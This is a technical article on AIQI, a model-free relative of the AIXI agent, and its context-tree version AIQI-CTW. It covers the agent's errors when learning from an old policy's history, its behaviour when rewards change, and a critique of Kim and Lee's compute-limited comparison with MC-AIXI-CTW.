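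A horizon of two steps is too short for AIQI's optimality theorem, which requires H = 9 for this discount factor and tolerance. But the error remains at H = 9. The old policy starts each episode afresh, so the later episodes add the same expected amount to the returns of both actions, and the difference between the forecasts is still 0.033.

The error does not have to last if AIQI stays in control. Because AIQI explores, it could have produced any finite part of the old history itself, with some small probability. Its optimality theorem holds with probability one, so it also holds after such a history, given the required settings and a grain of truth about AIQI's own returns. The gap then eventually falls within the tolerance.

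This may take a long time. Suppose that the old policy has played a million episodes, half of them starting with action 1, and AIQI's forecast is a simple average over all past episodes. AIQI starts with action 1 in only 0.5 per cent of new episodes, so it needs about 18 million new episodes before the average for action 1 overtakes the average for action 2. AIQI could adapt much sooner using a hypothesis that allows for a change of policy.

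### What a planner needs from the data

A model-based learner can use the same history differently. The old policy plays 1 twice in one episode out of 15, and a learner that predicts percepts learns from those episodes that this always leads to a reward of 1. This works however rarely the old policy chose that sequence, as long as it kept choosing it. A planner can then calculate that playing 1 twice is best.

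In Kim and Lee's proof, the class contains only the true environment, so AIXI would start with a correct model. But the argument also works for a larger class that contains the true environment. With a discount factor of ½, the next ten steps account for 99.9 per cent of the weight. Because the old policy follows any given plan for these steps with a probability of at least one in 760,000, the error for every such plan goes to zero as merging reduces the average error to zero, and the planner's policy becomes optimal.

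The old policy must keep trying every action that matters. If it never played 1 twice, its history would be equally consistent with an environment where that sequence gives 0. No policy is self-optimizing for both environments, so Hutter's theorem would not apply and the planner would have to rely on its prior.

A model without planning is not enough to avoid this error. Self-AIXI would learn the rules of this environment correctly, but it would also learn from the old policy's actions that it seldom plays 1 twice, so it would undervalue action 1 just as AIQI does. A learner can also avoid the error without a model. Q-learning would succeed in this small problem if its state included the step of the episode and the first action, because it updates the value of the first action towards the value of the best second action. AIQI fails because it learns on-policy, from complete returns that include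 the old policy's later choices.

### When the reward changes

In the formal setting, rewards are part of the percepts, so a new reward rule is a change in the environment. The two approaches differ more clearly if designers tell the agent the new rule. A model-based agent can keep its forecasts of observations, calculate the new rewards and search for a new plan. This works to the extent that its earlier experience covers the actions the new plan needs.

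AIQI forecasts returns under the old rewards. It could recalculate past returns from its stored history, but they would still come from behaviour aimed at the old reward. Suppose AIQI has learned to play 1 twice, with an exploration rate of 0.01. The designers now give a reward of 1 for playing 1 and then 2, and 0 for playing 1 twice, while starting with 2 still gives 0.267. In the recalculated history, action 2 follows action 1 only 0.5 per cent of the time, so AIQI's forecast is about 0.001 for starting with 1 and 0.067 for starting with 2. It starts with 2, although playing 1 and then 2 would give a return of 0.25.

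AIQI can correct this by exploring under the new rule, as it can after taking over from another policy. AIQI's forecasts combine the environment's behavior with the agent's policy and goals, so they are less reusable than AIXI's, which keep the environment's behavior separate.

### Does AIQI contain a hidden model?

One objection to calling AIQI model-free is that its hypotheses can be arbitrary programs, and a program that predicts returns may do so by simulating the environment. The class based on a reflective oracle contains at least one such program, which generates the true return-predictor by simulating the environment and AIQI's policy together.

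If the prior favours short programs, a simulator may also be one of the best hypotheses. Turning a program for the environment into a return-predictor takes only a fixed number of extra bits, because AIQI's definition has a fixed length once its settings are chosen. In chess against a simple opponent, the rules and the opponent are short to describe, while a list of the average result from every position would be enormous. A short return-predictor might well play out the game internally. Hutter describes the short programs that AIXI infers from its history as its knowledge and its models of the world. By that standard, AIQI could have such knowledge too.

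The objection is correct about what AIQI may represent, and it is compatible with Kim and Lee's conclusion that asymptotic optimality does not require an *explicit* world model. AIQI still differs from an agent like AIXI in two ways.

AIQI and AIXI differ in which hypotheses gain weight. In the example with two levers and a screen, simulating the screen does not improve the forecasts of returns, so a hypothesis gains no weight in AIQI for doing so. If two environments always lead to the same returns, AIQI need not learn which one it is in, whereas AIXI has to distinguish them whenever their observations differ.

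The agents also differ in what they can do with a hypothesis. AIXI can evaluate any plan under any of its hypotheses, whereas AIQI receives only probabilities of returns. Suppose AIQI's leading hypothesis for the two-step episodes contains a perfect simulator of the environment and a copy of the old policy. AIQI still gets a forecast of 0.033 for action 1, because it cannot replace the old policy with a better one and rerun the simulation. A simulator inside the hypothesis therefore would not prevent the error in Theorem 4.10.

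"Model-free" describes what AIQI's hypotheses predict and how the agent uses them, but the hypotheses may still contain models, depending on the hypothesis class. In the computable version of AIQI, the hypotheses are tables of contexts and cannot contain a simulator.

### Approximating AIXI with context trees

That version builds on MC-AIXI-CTW, an earlier approximation of AIXI. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced AIXI's class of programs with context trees and its exhaustive planning with random sampling. Hutter wrote in 2012 that MC-AIXI-CTW was the most powerful systematic approximation of AIXI so far.

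The agent writes all actions, observations and rewards as bits. Each hypothesis is a suffix tree, which predicts the next bit from the last few. For example, one tree might use a single probability whenever the last bit was 0, but two different probabilities, depending on the bit before it, whenever the last bit was 1. Each leaf of the tree represents one such context and estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 by counting the bits that have followed that context. After a ones and b zeros, the estimate is (a + ½)/(a + b + 1).

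Context tree weighting (CTW) is an algorithm that averages the predictions of all trees up to a chosen depth D. There are five trees of depth at most 2 and 458,330 of depth at most 5, but the algorithm does not have to go through them separately. For each context n, let K(n) be the probability that the counting rule gives to the bits seen in that context. The weighted probability P(n) is then

P(n) = ½ · K(n) + ½ · P(n0) · P(n1)

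where n0 and n1 are the two contexts that look one bit further back. At depth D, P(n) is simply K(n). *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) shows that this calculation gives the exact average over all trees, with a prior that favours small ones. For D = 2, the tree that ignores the past has weight ½, and the other four have weight ⅛ each. A new bit affects only the contexts along one path, so the cost of an update does not grow with the length of the history.

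To plan, MC-AIXI-CTW samples possible futures from this mixture. It samples more often from actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried, and averages the rewards. With enough samples, its estimates converge to those of an exhaustive search to the same depth.

Veness and colleagues also give guarantees for environments where the next percept depends, in a fixed way, only on the last n steps. If the trees are deep enough, the average squared error in the value of any fixed policy over b steps falls roughly like (log b)/b. If the agent can also recover from every mistake, they expect its average reward to approach the optimum over a long enough lifetime. They admit the argument about average reward is not completely rigorous, because the leaves can have any probability between 0 and 1, which makes the class uncountable.

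In practice, the agent built by Veness and colleagues needs random exploration because it cannot plan far enough ahead to account for the long-term benefits of gathering information. With enough experience and computation, it approached optimal play in eight small problems. The search took 0.1 seconds per step in the easiest and 12.6 seconds in the hardest. In a version of Pacman where the agent sees only its surroundings, it learned to look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues expect poor results on data that a small tree cannot predict well, such as images or sound.

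### AIQI-CTW

Kim and Lee's AIQI-CTW uses the same kind of trees to predict returns, with one mixture for each phase. For each action, the agent calculates the exact probability of every return level.

One of the test games is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until rock beats it, then play paper. Scissors loses to rock a third of the time, so the agent can exploit the repeated rock in a quarter of all rounds and earns 0.25 per round on average.

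MC-AIXI-CTW can find this strategy by looking two rounds ahead. AIQI-CTW has to find it in stages. It can first learn that paper does well after the opponent has won with rock. Once it usually plays paper in those rounds, the returns after playing scissors rise, and it can learn to prefer scissors in the other rounds.

At each step of this game, AIQI-CTW computes 27 probabilities, one for each combination of three actions and nine return levels. MC-AIXI-CTW simulates 200 futures of four steps each, or 800 steps in total. Veness and colleagues had already observed that agents that act on learned values usually need less computation per step than MC-AIXI-CTW, at least in small problems.

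### The 2026 comparison

Kim and Lee compared the two agents in three of the games that Veness and colleagues had used: rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker (played with three cards), and a 4 × 4 grid. In the grid, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching one corner and then restarts in a random cell, but it never observes its position. Kim and Lee ran each experiment with eight random seeds and plotted a moving average of the reward against computing time. AIQI-CTW did better in all three games within the limited time available.

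The table compares the settings with what Veness and colleagues needed for nearly optimal play.

| | Rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4 × 4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning depth of MC-AIXI-CTW, and H and N for AIQI-CTW | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW's simulations per step in the comparison | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Simulations per step for nearly optimal play | 5,000 | 250 | 500 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW's steps in the comparison | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
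| Steps of experience for nearly optimal play | 10,000 | 5 million | 25,000 |
| AIQI-CTW's steps in the comparison | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Kim and Lee reduced the search in the grid and the length of MC-AIXI-CTW's runs to keep computing time manageable. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. The comparison therefore supports the claim that AIQI-CTW earns more reward when computing time is scarce. It is much weaker evidence about which agent learns more from the same experience or eventually performs better.

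The exploration schedules make the curves harder to compare. Under the listed settings for rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI-CTW has a 95 per cent chance of taking a random action at step 5,000, while AIQI-CTW has a chance of about 61 per cent. The moving average includes the rewards from these random actions. Veness and colleagues avoided this problem by turning exploration off and measuring the average reward over 5,000 further steps.

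The games also require little planning. Veness and colleagues tested a simpler planner that chose its first action by assuming that all later actions would be random. It did as well as the full search in Kuhn poker and the grid, and only slightly worse in rock-paper-scissors (0.20 per round against 0.25). It did much worse than the full search, earning −0.97 per step against 3.97, in a game where the agent must listen for a tiger while seated, stand up and then choose a door. Kim and Lee's comparison did not include this game, which would better test whether predicted returns can replace planning.

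Computing time also depends on the implementation. Kim and Lee took MC-AIXI-CTW from the Python package pyaixi and adapted AIQI-CTW from the same code. This makes the comparison fairer, but the size of the advantage could change with other software. In *Even better Open-source AIT Software*, Noah (2026) announced a library that includes AIQI and claimed that its version of MC-AIXI-CTW is faster than pyaixi in every configuration tested. These are the developer's own benchmarks of speed and memory.

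The experiment does not test AIQI's optimality theorem, because it does not meet the theorem's requirement that N be larger than H. The agent may also have used undiscounted returns. This would explain why the numbers of return levels in rock-paper-scissors and the grid, 9 and 13, equal the numbers of possible reward totals over H steps.

The context trees are also not guaranteed to contain the true environment. In the grid, an agent that moves up three times can infer that it is in the top row, and it stays there if it then moves only left and right. But a tree of depth 96 covers only about 24 steps, so after 30 such moves its context no longer includes the upward moves. Even MC-AIXI-CTW's trees can therefore only approximate this environment.

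A further problem for AIQI-CTW's trees is that the agent's returns change as it learns. If one context has produced 1,000 returns averaging 0.3 while the agent was mostly exploring, and then 100 averaging 0.8 after it learned to play well, the counts in that context still imply an average of about 0.35. MC-AIXI-CTW's counts of the opponent's moves in rock-paper-scissors do not become outdated like this, because the opponent follows the same rule however the agent plays.
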